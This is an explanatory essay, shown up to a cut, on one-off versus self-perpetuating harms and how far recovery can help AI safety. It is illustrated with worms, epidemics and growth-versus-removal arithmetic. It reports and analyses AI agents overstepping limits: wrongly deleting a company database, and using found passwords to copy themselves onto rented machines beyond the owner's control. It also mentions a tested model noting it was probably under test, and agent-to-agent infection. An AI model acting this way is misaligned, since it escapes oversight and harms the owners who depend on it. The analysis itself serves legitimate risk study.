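# Self-perpetuating and one-off harms: what recovery can and cannot do for AI safety

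## One-off harms, lasting harms and what recovery means

Recovery after a failure means keeping essential services going, restoring what was lost, and changing equipment or habits so that the next failure does less damage. It has become a large part of the plan in AI safety, the field concerned with serious harms from artificial intelligence, because developers cannot prevent every failure. How much recovery helps depends on whether the cause of the harm is still active when repairs begin.

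A small online shop lets an AI agent tidy up its computer systems. (An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and run in a loop so that it can take many steps towards a goal by itself.) The agent mistakes the live customer database for an old test copy, deletes it, reports that the job is finished and stops. The shop cannot take orders for a day. But no more data disappears after the first minute, and the agent has already stopped by the time anyone notices.

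At another shop, an agent with much the same job finds the passwords for some rented computers. It copies its own program onto them and runs the copies. The owner finds out and shuts down the original. The copies keep running on machines that the owner does not control and in some cases cannot identify, and during the night one of the copies makes another.

The shop that lost its database recovers by restoring it from a backup, which is a copy of the data kept in a separate place. Staff re-enter the orders that came in after the last backup and remove the agent's permission to delete things, and the incident is over. The shop whose agent copied itself could do all of this correctly and the incident would continue, because the copies would still be on other machines. Somebody has to find them, and whoever runs those machines has to remove them. Until then, the same agent could damage whatever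 the shop repairs.

Deleted databases are already a problem. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's data in nine seconds and then apologized. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, from Tom's Hardware, describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly erased a finished season and months of work. The editors would have to redo only the work done since the last backup, or all of it if they had no usable backup. In either case, the damage has a fixed size and people can start repairing it immediately.

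Self-copying incidents have a long history in ordinary software in the form of worms, which are malicious programs that spread from machine to machine without a person's help. A virus has to attach itself to an existing program or file to spread, according to IEEE's *Worm*. The entry *worm* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, traces the word to a "tapeworm" program in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*. It describes the most famous early worm, which Robert T. Morris released in 1988, as a "benign" program that got out of control. Morris's worm reached an estimated 6,000 systems on the early internet, according to IEEE's *Computer worms*. Even if Morris meant no harm, his intentions made little difference once the program was loose, because its spread no longer depended on what he wanted.

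### A bomb explodes once

The best-known statement of the contrast is from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) worried about robots, engineered organisms and "nanobots", machines built at the scale of molecules. Joy thought these differed from earlier dangerous technologies because they could make more of themselves: "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many".

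Joy drew two conclusions from this. First, nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and germ and chemical weapons tended to require large-scale programmes, but a replicator does most of the production itself, so a small group with the right knowledge might be enough. Second, if a single escaped machine can turn into billions, a laboratory accident could have consequences that no clean-up would undo. Joy wrote of such machines that "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents". This challenges the habit of fixing things after they break, and engineers still dispute how far the argument holds.

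The idea was much older than the essay. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* documents writers voicing the fear of runaway self-copying machines in every decade from the 1910s on. The theory came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who in lectures in the late 1940s asked how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. This seemed impossible because machine tools are normally more complicated than the things they make. Von Neumann's solution was to give the machine a written description to work from. One part of the machine builds whatever a description specifies, another copies the description, and a controller runs these parts in turn and attaches the copy to the finished product. When the machine is given a description of itself, it builds a second machine that can repeat the process. *From Idea to Reality* recounts that von Neumann also wanted machines that could do other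 useful jobs and become more complex over generations.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler warned that molecular replicators might outcompete living things. In a passage that Joy quotes, he wrote that they could be "too tough, small, and rapidly spreading to stop", at least if people made no preparation. Nanotechnology enthusiasts called this the "gray goo problem".

Drexler later changed his emphasis. In a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, which Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) summarises, he argued that nanotechnology does not need self-replicating machines. A desktop factory with fixed parts would be simpler and more efficient, and a part removed from it would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that governments can and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator. Their remedy was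 to prevent runaway replication by design rather than to get better at cleaning up after it.

Joy thought the breakthrough leading to molecular assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one. Joy also dismissed the case that now matters most, which is replication on computer networks. After 25 years of working on them, Joy judged that replication there "can be a nuisance", which at worst disables a machine or takes down a network, and saw the real danger in the physical world. That was a fair description of what most programs could reach in 2000, but people now connect AI agents to things that matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, identifies the ability to act on connected systems as the important difference between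 agents and earlier generative AI. Software also lacks the safeguard that Phoenix and Drexler found for nanotechnology, which is that a molecular factory can do its job without copying itself. Every computer copies files all day, using almost no resources.

A one-off harm is a harm whose cause stops acting by itself once the event is over, leaving only the damage. A self-perpetuating harm is one whose cause keeps acting, and may grow, unless someone removes it. Either kind can be large or small. The bomb on Hiroshima did far more harm than any computer worm, and the injuries lasted for the rest of people's lives, but it was a one-off harm because the explosion was over in moments. A worm that has slowed down only a dozen office computers is self-perpetuating because it keeps acting until someone removes it.

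A one-off harm can still be repeated. Joy recalls that the bombing of Nagasaki came three days after Hiroshima. Each explosion was a single event, but the people and factories behind them were still at work. Similarly, an agent that deletes a database and stops may delete another next week if its owner restarts it with the same permissions. These harms are one-off because they don't happen again unless somebody decides to act again.

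A cause of harm can keep going by staying in place (persistence), multiplying (replication) or changing in response to the measures against it (adaptation). Joy's essay has good examples of adaptation, in which the remedy helped to produce a harder problem: overuse of antibiotics led to resistant bacteria, and spraying mosquitoes with the insecticide DDT led to mosquitoes that could survive it. Joy describes them as unintended consequences, not as replication.

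### Three ways to recover

Recovery-based safety means managing risk mainly by limiting, repairing and learning from failures rather than by trying to prevent them all. It draws on three strategies familiar from ordinary life.

Resilience is the ability of a system or society to keep working under harm and to return to normal afterwards. A hospital with a diesel generator is resilient to a power cut because surgeons can go on operating while the electricity company repairs the line, but only for as long as the fuel lasts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines resilience for whole societies as the ability to absorb, adapt to and recover from "shocks and harms". According to IISD's summary of the assessment, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends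 Solutions*, this includes stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats.

Rollback means restoring a system to an earlier saved state. A writer who has ruined a chapter can open yesterday's version and continue from there. Computer administrators do the same with backups, and can often rebuild a whole machine without finding out exactly what went wrong. They lose any changes made after the backup, and they need a backup from before the trouble started.

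Learning after failure means using one failure to prevent or soften the next. For example, a family buys a smoke alarm after a frying pan catches fire. On a larger scale, the Morris worm directly prompted the creation of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, as IEEE notes. In software, learning usually produces a patch, a change to a program that fixes a flaw in it. AI developers learn through post-deployment monitoring, tracking how a model behaves in real use and correcting the problems that turn up.

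A patch protects a machine only after it is installed. Attackers can use a "zero-day" vulnerability before a patch exists, because the software's maker does not yet know about the flaw and has had zero days to fix it.

### Why recovery is attractive

The strongest reason for relying on recovery is that people repeatedly fail to foresee how technologies will go wrong. Steam boilers, bridges and airliners became safer partly because engineers studied failures, many of a kind nobody had thought to test for. Testing has a further weakness with AI because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of Apollo Research, an organisation that tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 for alignment, meaning whether a model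 behaves as its makers intend. Apollo could not treat its results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment because its output so often included remarks that it was probably in a test.

Waiting for events also has some merit as policy. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Recovery seems to resolve this dilemma. A society that can absorb early failures and learn from them can let people use a new technology before anyone fully understands it, and can write rules that fit the problems that actually occur.

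The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus covered assessing risks, building safer systems, and controlling them once they are in use. After a year of growing misuse and malfunction, the 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, says that prevention alone is insufficient and adds societal resilience as a fourth pillar. It does not present resilience as a replacement for prevention, and it says that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. At least some of the failures that people now cite as proof that prevention cannot work therefore happened because developers did not try it.

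The Singapore Consensus relies on resilience most heavily for open-weight models. A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, while others release open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify. The developer of an open-weight model can patch the official version but cannot recall the copies on other people's disks or make their owners install the patch. The Consensus estimates that the best open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. Their safeguards are fairly easy to remove, and the risks spread "irreversibly" once the weights are public. Because prevention cannot be relied on after that point, the Consensus calls research on resilience essential.

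That reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since preparation is most of what people can still do once a file can't be recalled. But it means that experts recommend recovery most strongly for a case in which nobody can withdraw the source of the harm. Most experience with recovery comes from power cuts, crashes and deleted files, which are problems that end by themselves or when a repair crew arrives.

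In the earlier example of the shop whose agent copied itself, spare systems could keep orders moving, a backup could restore lost data, and a patch could close the hole the agent used to get out. These are all worth having, but we also need to know which of the three strategies work only if the cause has already stopped, and what people can do if it hasn't.

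## What makes a harm self-perpetuating

Unrepaired damage usually gets more expensive, whatever caused it, so growing harm doesn't show that the cause is still at work. If everyone stopped responding today, there would be more harm next month both at the shop whose agent copied itself and at the shop that lost its database. The second shop can't take orders, so it loses money every day until someone restores the backup.

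The two shops differ in whether the same cause would do new damage by next month if people repaired everything tonight and then did nothing more. The shop with the restored database would be fine, but the shop with copies of its agent running on strangers' machines might have to repair new damage.

### Persistence, replication and adaptation

Persistence means that the cause of a harm stays active, or can become active again, after the first damage. The repair-and-go-home question tests for this. Dormant causes also count, such as a landmine that may lie in a field for twenty years before anyone steps on it.

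Replication means that the cause makes working copies of itself, which can each do harm and make further copies. The test is to leave the cause alone for a month, count the working copies, and, if there are more, check whether the new ones can also make copies. A cluster bomb scatters hundreds of small bombs, but it does not replicate because none of them can make more bombs.

A cause adapts when it changes what it does in response to obstacles, including the defenders' measures. Defenders can test for this by repeating next month exactly what worked this month and seeing whether it works less well because the cause has changed. A burglar who tries a window after finding the door locked is adapting, but a river that rises over a flood wall is not, because it would have risen just as far without the wall.

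Adaptation does not require intelligence. The bacteria in Joy's essay became resistant only because antibiotics killed the susceptible ones and left the resistant ones to multiply. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing paper published by the UN's disaster-risk office, puts the deaths associated with bacterial resistance in 2019 at 4.95 million.

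Persistence, self-copying and adaptation are separate properties, though they are easy to confuse because bacteria and viruses have all three. Radioactive dust persists for decades without copying itself or adapting. A guided missile may adapt by dodging an interceptor, but it still explodes only once. Adaptation alone therefore does not make a harm self-perpetuating, although it makes a cause that persists much harder to remove.

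Replication can also keep a harm going when no single copy lasts. Some worms live only in a computer's working memory, so restarting the machine removes them. But if another machine on the network still has the worm, the restarted one may catch it again within minutes. A test on a single computer would make the worm seem easy to remove.

### Sorting the hard cases

| Harm | Persists? | Copies itself? | Adapts? | What ends it if nobody acts |
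|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical spill | Only if the leak continues or the chemical lasts | No | No | Dilution and breakdown |
| Radioactive contamination | Yes, while fading | No | No | Radioactive decay |
| Wildfire | For days or weeks | Yes | No | Rain or lack of fuel |
| Flu virus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too few people left who can catch it |
| Worm with fixed code | Yes | Yes | No | Too few vulnerable machines |
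| Human intruder in a network | Yes | No | Yes | The intruder loses interest |
| Published model weights | Yes | No, people copy them | No, people modify them | People stop keeping and using the file |
| Bad model output that later models learn from | Yes | Yes, through training | Not usually | Better data outweighs it |

A solvent spill from an overturned lorry is a one-off harm if the solvent evaporates by evening. In the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, the oil kept coming. Stauffer and colleagues recount that BP and the authorities underestimated the spill at first and tried several methods that failed to stop the leak. Until the leak stopped, fresh oil could reach a beach that crews had just cleaned. A chemical that does not break down, such as lead in soil, remains even after the leak has stopped.

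Radioactive contamination shows that a self-perpetuating harm need not grow. Caesium-137, one of the main long-lived contaminants from reactor accidents, loses half its radioactivity about every 30 years, so about an eighth remains after 90 years. Wind and water can move it but cannot make more of it. Officials can therefore map the contaminated area and fence it off, although Stauffer and colleagues note that it may cover thousands of square kilometres.

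A wildfire replicates, since each burning tree can light others, but it also burns the fuel it needs to continue. Whether it counts as self-perpetuating therefore depends on the period considered, and "next month" is only a convenient default. A sensible period is roughly the time responders need to do something useful, which might be hours for a fire and years for a poisoned field. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2015) raised a similar problem about recovery. What counts as permanent depends on the time scale, since even the ice sheets of an ice age eventually retreat.

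If defenders disable one account that a human intruder has stolen, the intruder can switch to another, and may have left hidden entrances ("backdoors") on a dozen machines. But the backdoors don't create more backdoors, and the intruder can work only so many hours. An AI agent doing the same job would not have that limit if it could copy itself.

Published model weights are harder to classify, because people make the copies. A flu virus and a worm also depend on something else to copy them, namely the cells or computers they infect. The useful distinction is that nobody has to decide to make each new copy of a virus or worm, whereas a person decides to download a model. Laws, prices and the arrival of a better model can therefore slow the copying of weights, although none of these deletes the copies that people already have. Weights become self-copying only if somebody runs the model as an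 agent that can copy its own weights without further help.

For the last row of the table, suppose a model invents a medical "fact" and a website publishes it. A developer collects that page along with millions of others to train a new model, which repeats the claim to users, some of whom publish it again. The developer decided to train a model, but nobody decided to copy the error, so by the same dividing line this is replication. It is slow, because each generation takes a training run, and unreliable, because accurate statements are copied too and developers can filter their data. An error spreads only if it gains more repetitions in each generation than it loses, and most errors may never do so.

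### Four distinctions that are easy to confuse with this one

Size is the easiest property to separate from self-perpetuation, as the comparison of Hiroshima with a small office worm showed. COVID-19 persisted, replicated and adapted, but Stauffer and colleagues estimate that it killed 6 to 20 million people, or around 0.1% of the world's population. That is about a hundredth of their threshold for a global catastrophe.

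An irreversible harm can still be one-off. If someone deletes the only copy of a family's photographs, the photographs are lost forever, but no further damage follows. People can sometimes completely undo a self-perpetuating harm, as when administrators clear a worm from every machine before it has damaged anything. A system can also survive even if the cause of the harm stays forever. According to the blog post *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), an invasive species can devastate an ecosystem, but the ecosystem then settles into a new equilibrium instead of collapsing.

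Risk classifications tend to treat these features separately. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) includes scale, irreversibility and cascading as separate parts of the definition of systemic risk. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats speed, cascading and difficulty of reversal separately. Chin's own scheme has seven dimensions, including intent, reach and whether the causal path is linear. Feedback loops come under linearity, but the scheme has no separate entry for a cause that keeps acting after the damage is repaired.

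Stauffer and colleagues list "exponential growth and self-propagation" as one of ten characteristics shared by hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe. They list it separately from cascading impacts, irreversible shifts and the overwhelming of recovery capacity. Before describing these characteristics, they asked experts which of 302 hazards on an international list could escalate in this way, and used 254 responses to pick out ten. Respondents also named AI and climate change, which were not on the list.

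Their historical cases show why the separation is useful. They chose the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016 to illustrate self-propagation. It grew to more than 28,000 cases and over 11,000 deaths while the World Health Organization and the affected countries were slow to respond. They chose Hurricane Katrina to illustrate overwhelmed capacity, which shows that a one-off harm can overwhelm recovery through its force alone. However, the list of shared characteristics doesn't fit all ten hazards, since it includes volcanic gases, which do not multiply. The survey also measured opinion, sometimes from few people. The 100% agreement on armed conflict came from 26 answers.

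*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" path to catastrophe from an "accumulative" one. On the decisive path, an abrupt event caused by a superintelligent system leads to human extinction or permanent decline. On the accumulative path, smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In the paper's example of the accumulative path, set in 2040, years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and unemployment have weakened institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents, markets crash, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to coordinate.

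Kasirzadeh's decisive and accumulative paths don't correspond to one-off and self-perpetuating harms. On the decisive path, the harm is fast but self-perpetuating, because the computing power the system acquires makes it better at acquiring more. On the accumulative path, many of the disruptions could be one-off. They add up because each arrives before society has recovered from the last, and Kasirzadeh's diagram of the process shows partial recoveries within an overall decline.

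Calling a harm one-off is therefore only partly reassuring. A shop can restore a deleted database, but it could not stay in business if it had to restore one every hour. Kasirzadeh offers a thought experiment without measuring how close real societies are to that condition, and leaves the setting of critical thresholds to other work.

A cascade is a chain of failures, each causing the next. When a power station fails, the extra load may knock out neighbouring stations, and hospitals and phone networks may then fail too. The damage can be enormous, but these failures don't recreate the original cause, so the grid stays up once engineers have restored it. A cascade perpetuates itself only if its effects strengthen whatever started it.

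*Disempowerment spirals*, an essay on how complex systems fail, describes one such loop. In a disempowerment spiral, a continuing threat reduces people's ability to respond to it, which lets it do more damage and reduce their ability further. Organised crime can take over a city this way, by frightening witnesses and corrupting the police. HIV similarly destroys the immune system that would otherwise fight it, after which normally minor infections can kill.

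The essay divides the ability to respond into reasoning, implementation and coordination. An infiltrator who alters an intelligence service's files damages its reasoning. Bombing that destroys a country's semiconductor factories damages implementation, and political polarisation damages coordination. Such damage can help answer the essay's question about existential risk: "if something gets bad enough, why don't people just stop it?" By the time it looks bad enough, people may have lost the ability to stop it.

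The essay's critical threshold is the point after which the people affected can no longer regain control without outside help. It usually comes well before the damage is at its worst. A member of a cult may still have savings and a few friends outside on the day when leaving becomes unrealistic. The damage so far is therefore a poor guide to how much time is left for anyone relying on recovery. A cause can also become impossible to remove without getting any stronger, if the people who would remove it get weaker. The essay acknowledges that the threshold usually can't be pinpointed, and that it has no "tight argument" for its view that most existential risks resemble such spirals. Its examples make the mechanism plausible but don't show how common it is.

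### Do spreading harms need different rules?

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), the risk writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four colleagues argued that they do. The paper began with harm that stays local, where people can estimate risks from past data and weigh harms against benefits because a mistake does limited damage and others can learn from it. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but the error doesn't make other pedestrians step into the road.

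Harm that propagates through a connected system has no such limit, and in the worst case it ends in what they call ruin, a loss from which the system cannot recover. Small risks of ruin add up when people keep taking them. If each exposure carries the same independent probability *p* of ruin, the chance of at least one ruin in *n* exposures is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each exposure carries a one in ten thousand chance of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 63% after 10,000 exposures and over 99% after 50,000. Taleb and colleagues add that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is in effect infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh it. They would put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an action that might cause ruin.

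They sort technologies by how easily harm spreads through the surrounding system, which they think analysts can judge without calculating the probability of a disaster. They consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis enough for nuclear energy in small amounts, because an accident would do mostly local damage. They don't consider it enough for genetically modified crops, because the plants can spread uncontrollably and cross with wild relatives.

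Their comparison is between local harm that is recoverable and systemic harm that is irreversible, but harms often spread widely without being irreversible. Most computer worms do, since people eventually clean them up. The case for avoiding a risk no matter what that requires therefore applies only where a harm both spreads and cannot be undone. Their more modest advice, to put boundaries in the system so that a failure in one part can't reach the rest, applies to any harm that spreads.

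The main objection is that almost anything can be described as propagating. If so, a rule against propagating harm forbids either everything or whatever the people who wrote it already disliked. Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle* had argued earlier, and more generally, that every option carries risks, so precaution against all of them would rule out every step, including doing nothing. The commentary *Nassim Nicholas Taleb looks at the risks threatening humanity* (2016) calls the demand to avoid ruin at all costs "operationally useless", because so many scenarios could end in ruin.

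Other critics objected to the sorting itself. Giovanni Tagliabue, a philosopher of the life sciences, asked why a genetically modified sugar beet should spread across the planet when a conventional one stays in its field (*Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped "GMO" pseudo-category*, Genetic Literacy Project, 2015). Curry argued that carbon dioxide acts globally but the resulting risks are regional, so one can describe the same hazard as a single global threat or as a sum of local ones. Forrester drew on the physicist David Deutsch to argue that people can be wrong about the consequences of a decision, so a mistake that looks small may turn out to be large (*Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper*, 2019).

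Taleb and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that small disturbances grow only under specific conditions, and that nature has survived trillions of them. This was their reply to the objection that scratching one's nose could end life on Earth, in the way that a butterfly's wings supposedly cause a hurricane. Oceans, deserts and mountains divide the planet into fairly independent parts, which is why even forest fires stay small on a global scale. In *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*, Taleb also wrote that a good objection would show that in a particular field harm does not spread, or that extreme outcomes don't dominate the total.

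This reply answers the nose-scratching example. It is a weaker answer about crops, because Tagliabue's beet example is the kind of objection Taleb asked for. Tagliabue uses it to question whether that particular plant would spread at all, and a general rule for modified organisms does not settle that.

The broader objection becomes manageable if anyone who calls a harm propagating has to name what gets copied and how one copy produces the next. Both are easy to name for a worm. To claim that "fear spreads after a bombing", they would have to show that frightened people frighten others faster than people calm down, which may be true for a day and false by the end of the week. Forrester's worry remains, because an answer given before an event is a forecast. Robert Morris, whose worm got out of control in 1988, could have said exactly what his program copied and still been wrong about how far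 it would spread.

### The same worm in two networks

The dispute over crops shows that nobody can classify a hazard by looking at the hazard alone. The fungus that nearly wiped out the American chestnut in the twentieth century came from Asia, where chestnut trees had long lived with it. It did far more damage to the American trees, which had no resistance.

A computer worm likewise lasts where new copies appear faster than people remove them. Suppose a worm enters an office network where nearly every computer is patched against it and administrators clean infected machines within a day. Most copies will be gone before they reach another vulnerable machine, and the worm dies out within a week. In a network of unpatched computers that nobody checks, the same worm may spread from each infected machine to several others.

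The setting includes the number of similar targets, the connections between them and the people on duty. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, a scheme from existential risk researchers, reflects this by separately recording the critical system affected, how the harm spreads, and the failures of prevention and mitigation. In AI, the setting also includes the choice of model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* warns of a "monoculture effect" if much critical infrastructure comes to depend on one model, because a flaw that can be exploited in one installation could then be exploited in the others.

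Even the deletion of the database can become a self-perpetuating harm. Suppose the shop's owner has set a timer that restarts the AI agent every night with the same instructions and permissions. The agent still stops after each deletion and is no more capable than before. But staff who restore the database during the day will find it missing again the next morning, until someone turns off the timer or removes the agent's permission to delete.

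## Growth, delay and removal: when recovery can keep up

Two rates decide whether people can clear up a harm that copies itself. The spread rate, written λ (lambda), is the number of new copies that each existing copy makes per day. The removal rate, μ (mu), is the number of copies that people remove per existing copy per day. If there are *N* copies, then

change in *N* per day = (λ − μ)*N*

*N* is on the right-hand side because every copy can make more, so twice as many copies produce twice as many new ones. The number of copies grows if λ is larger than μ and shrinks if μ is larger. If the two are equal, the number stays constant even though the clean-up team keeps removing copies.

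The equation also covers causes that persist without copying themselves, for which λ is zero. A slow team clearing landmines eventually finishes because nothing replaces the mines it removes, but an equally slow team may never finish removing something that copies itself.

Suppose the shop's agent has copied itself onto rented computers, and the copies double every three days if nobody interferes. Then λ is about 0.23 per day (0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 3). Three days is an invented figure that keeps the arithmetic simple, though Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, also expect "a doubling time of days" for a small model spreading across cheap household devices.

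### What a delay costs

For the shop that lost its database, a day's delay costs about the same in the fourth week as in the first.

The other shop's agent grows from one copy to 32 after 15 days and 1,024 after 30. If each copy does $10 of damage a day, the total damage is $10 times the number of copies added so far, divided by λ. This is about $1,300 by day 15 and $44,000 by day 30, so the copies do 32 times as much damage in the second half of the month as in the first. A team that halves its reaction delay by starting on day 15 instead of day 30 has one thirty-second as many copies to find.

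The number of copies grows by 26% a day, so the team must remove about 21% of them every day to keep the number steady. The table shows the outcome if the team starts on day 30.

| Copies removed each day | Daily change in the number | What happens to the 1,024 copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | +26% | They double in 3 days |
| 10% | +13% | They double in 5½ days |
| 20% | +0.8% | They double in 88 days |
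| 25% | −5.5% | One is left after about 4 months |
| 30% | −12% | One is left after about 8 weeks |
| 50% | −37% | One is left after about 15 days |

A team that removes 20% of the copies a day, only slightly less than 25%, never finishes. Even the team that removes 30% a day has to delete about 3,300 copies to get rid of 1,024, because the remaining copies keep making new ones.

Suppose instead that the team removes 99% of the copies in one weekend and then stops. About ten copies remain. If they spread as before, they will be back to their original number in about 20 days, because growing a hundredfold takes between six and seven doublings. If people repair 99% of the damage from a one-off harm, the remaining 1% will not have grown 20 days later. The percentage repaired is therefore a good measure of progress only when the harm doesn't copy itself.

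### When the targets run out

Doubling can't go on for ever. After 60 days the formula gives more than a million copies, but there may be only 10,000 computers that the agent can get into. As they fill up, more and more attempts hit a machine that already has a copy. Epidemiologists handle this by letting the spread rate fall as the infected share rises:

λ = β(1 − *i*)

Here β (beta) is the spread rate when every target is open, and *i* is the share of targets already infected. Early on, *i* is close to zero and growth looks exponential. With 10,000 targets, there would be about 930 copies on day 30, close to the 1,024 given by the simpler formula. By day 45, that formula gives about 33,000, but the true figure would be 7,700. The curve then flattens near 10,000 because the agent has run out of computers, though this can look like a successful defence.

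The outcome changes if people clean machines without closing the hole that let the agent in, because each cleaned machine becomes a target again. The infected share settles where new infections balance removals. Setting β(1 − *i*) equal to μ gives

*i* = 1 − μ/β

If people remove copies at half the rate at which the copies could spread, half the machines stay infected. In the example, that removal rate is about 11% a day. With 10,000 machines, the team cleans nearly 600 a day and the agent infects the same number, indefinitely. Conficker, a worm from 2008, was still infecting computers many years later.

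*AgentWorm* (2026) applies this formula to attacks that spread from one AI agent to another. It takes the success rate of each contact from experiments and assumes that an infected agent contacts five others per interaction cycle. If people clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the spread rate is 21 to 32 times the removal rate, which leaves at least 95% of agents infected. By the same formula, cleaning half of the infected agents per cycle would still leave roughly 36% to 58% of all agents infected.

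Patching a machine is better than cleaning it because patching takes the machine out of the pool of targets. The share of machines that people have to patch before the infection dies out by itself is also 1 − μ/β. In the example with half the machines infected, patching any half of all the machines would be enough.

The worm Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in 2001, had a much higher threshold. Moore, Shannon and claffy (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected machines in less than 14 hours on 19 July. Restarting a machine removed the worm but not the flaw it exploited, and some machines were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch. Much of the daily clean-up was accidental. During August the number of infected machines fell in the evening, as people switched off their office computers, and rose sharply at around eight in the morning, local time,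 as the worm reinfected them.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes. If each machine restarted about once a day, the formula implies that people would have had to patch roughly 96% of vulnerable machines before restarts alone could end the outbreak. The actual share was far lower. The worm's author had programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th of each month, and experts expected it back on 1 August. Moore, Shannon and claffy checked 10,000 of the affected machines each day and found that the patched share rose by only 1.5% a day in the last week of July, despite heavy news coverage. The worm returned as expected and infected about 275,000 machines in a day. The patched share climbed from 32% to 64% only after that.

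### Spread before anyone notices

People can't remove copies they haven't noticed, and epidemiologists have worked out how much this matters for controlling outbreaks. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) asked when isolating sick people is enough to stop an outbreak without a vaccine or treatment. The answer depends on *R*₀ and θ (theta). *R*₀ is the average number of people whom one case infects when everyone is susceptible. θ is the share of those infections passed on by people who don't yet have symptoms or never develop them.

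If doctors isolated everyone at the first symptom, each case would still infect *R*₀ × θ people. The outbreak shrinks only if that number is below one, which means that

θ < 1/*R*₀

This is the earlier condition with a limit on what removal can achieve. A copy that makes λ new copies a day and survives for an average of 1/μ days makes λ/μ copies on average in its lifetime, so *R*₀ is above one exactly when λ is larger than μ. But isolation can't shorten the time before symptoms appear, however good the hospitals are.

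In the 2003 Hong Kong outbreak of SARS, each case infected two to four others, and Fraser and colleagues estimated that less than 11% of transmission (θ) came before symptoms. With an *R*₀ of three, perfect isolation would leave at most 0.33 new infections per case, and the outbreak would end. For pandemic influenza, they put θ between 30% and 50%. If a flu were as contagious as SARS and had a θ of 40%, perfect isolation would leave 1.2 new infections per case, and the outbreak would keep growing. For HIV, θ was above 80%, and they concluded that isolating patients and tracing their contacts would have done little to control the early pandemic.

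Isolation is never perfect, of course. If it works for a fraction ε of cases, the number of new infections per case becomes

*R*₀(1 − ε + εθ)

For a smallpox outbreak with *R*₀ at 6 and θ at 10%, perfect isolation leaves 0.6 new infections per case, while isolation that works 90% of the time leaves 1.14, so the outbreak keeps growing. To stop it, health workers would also have to trace each patient's contacts and quarantine them before they fell ill. Fraser and colleagues predicted that smallpox would be controllable with these added measures, even at the highest plausible *R*₀.

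Delay has the same effect as silent spread. If a patient waits two days before going to hospital, the infections from those two days count towards θ. In Hong Kong the wait got shorter during the outbreak as officials urged people to report early, so a population can improve its own chances of containing an outbreak.

The estimates in the 2004 paper were rough (the upper limit for flu came from one outbreak in a boys' boarding school), but the principle has held up. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggests that the timing of symptoms may explain why SARS was far easier to control than COVID-19. But *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* found that as people with symptoms isolated sooner, those with few symptoms probably caused a larger share of the remaining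 infections, even though total transmission fell. A rising θ in the middle of an outbreak can therefore be a sign that isolation is working.

For software, a symptom is anything that prompts someone to investigate, such as a crash or an unexpected bill. Code Red produced an obvious symptom by defacing web pages on some of the machines it infected. CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw, stayed dormant for a day on each new machine before spreading. This delay makes contacts harder to trace. Moore, Shannon and claffy pointed out that an administrator who checked the connection logs from when the trouble started would find nothing unusual, because the infection had arrived a day earlier.

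### How fast defenders would have to be

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations to estimate how quickly defenders would have had to react to a worm like Code Red. Each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses a second. About 360,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so an infected machine found a new victim about every 20 minutes. They counted a defence as fully effective if, in 95 out of 100 runs, it kept the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

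The study compared two defences against the worm. Defenders who block addresses keep a list of infected machines and refuse all traffic from them. They had to identify each infected machine within 20 minutes, before it found its next victim. Defenders who filter content refuse any traffic that contains a recognisable piece of the worm's code. They had two hours, because one detection protects everybody against every copy.

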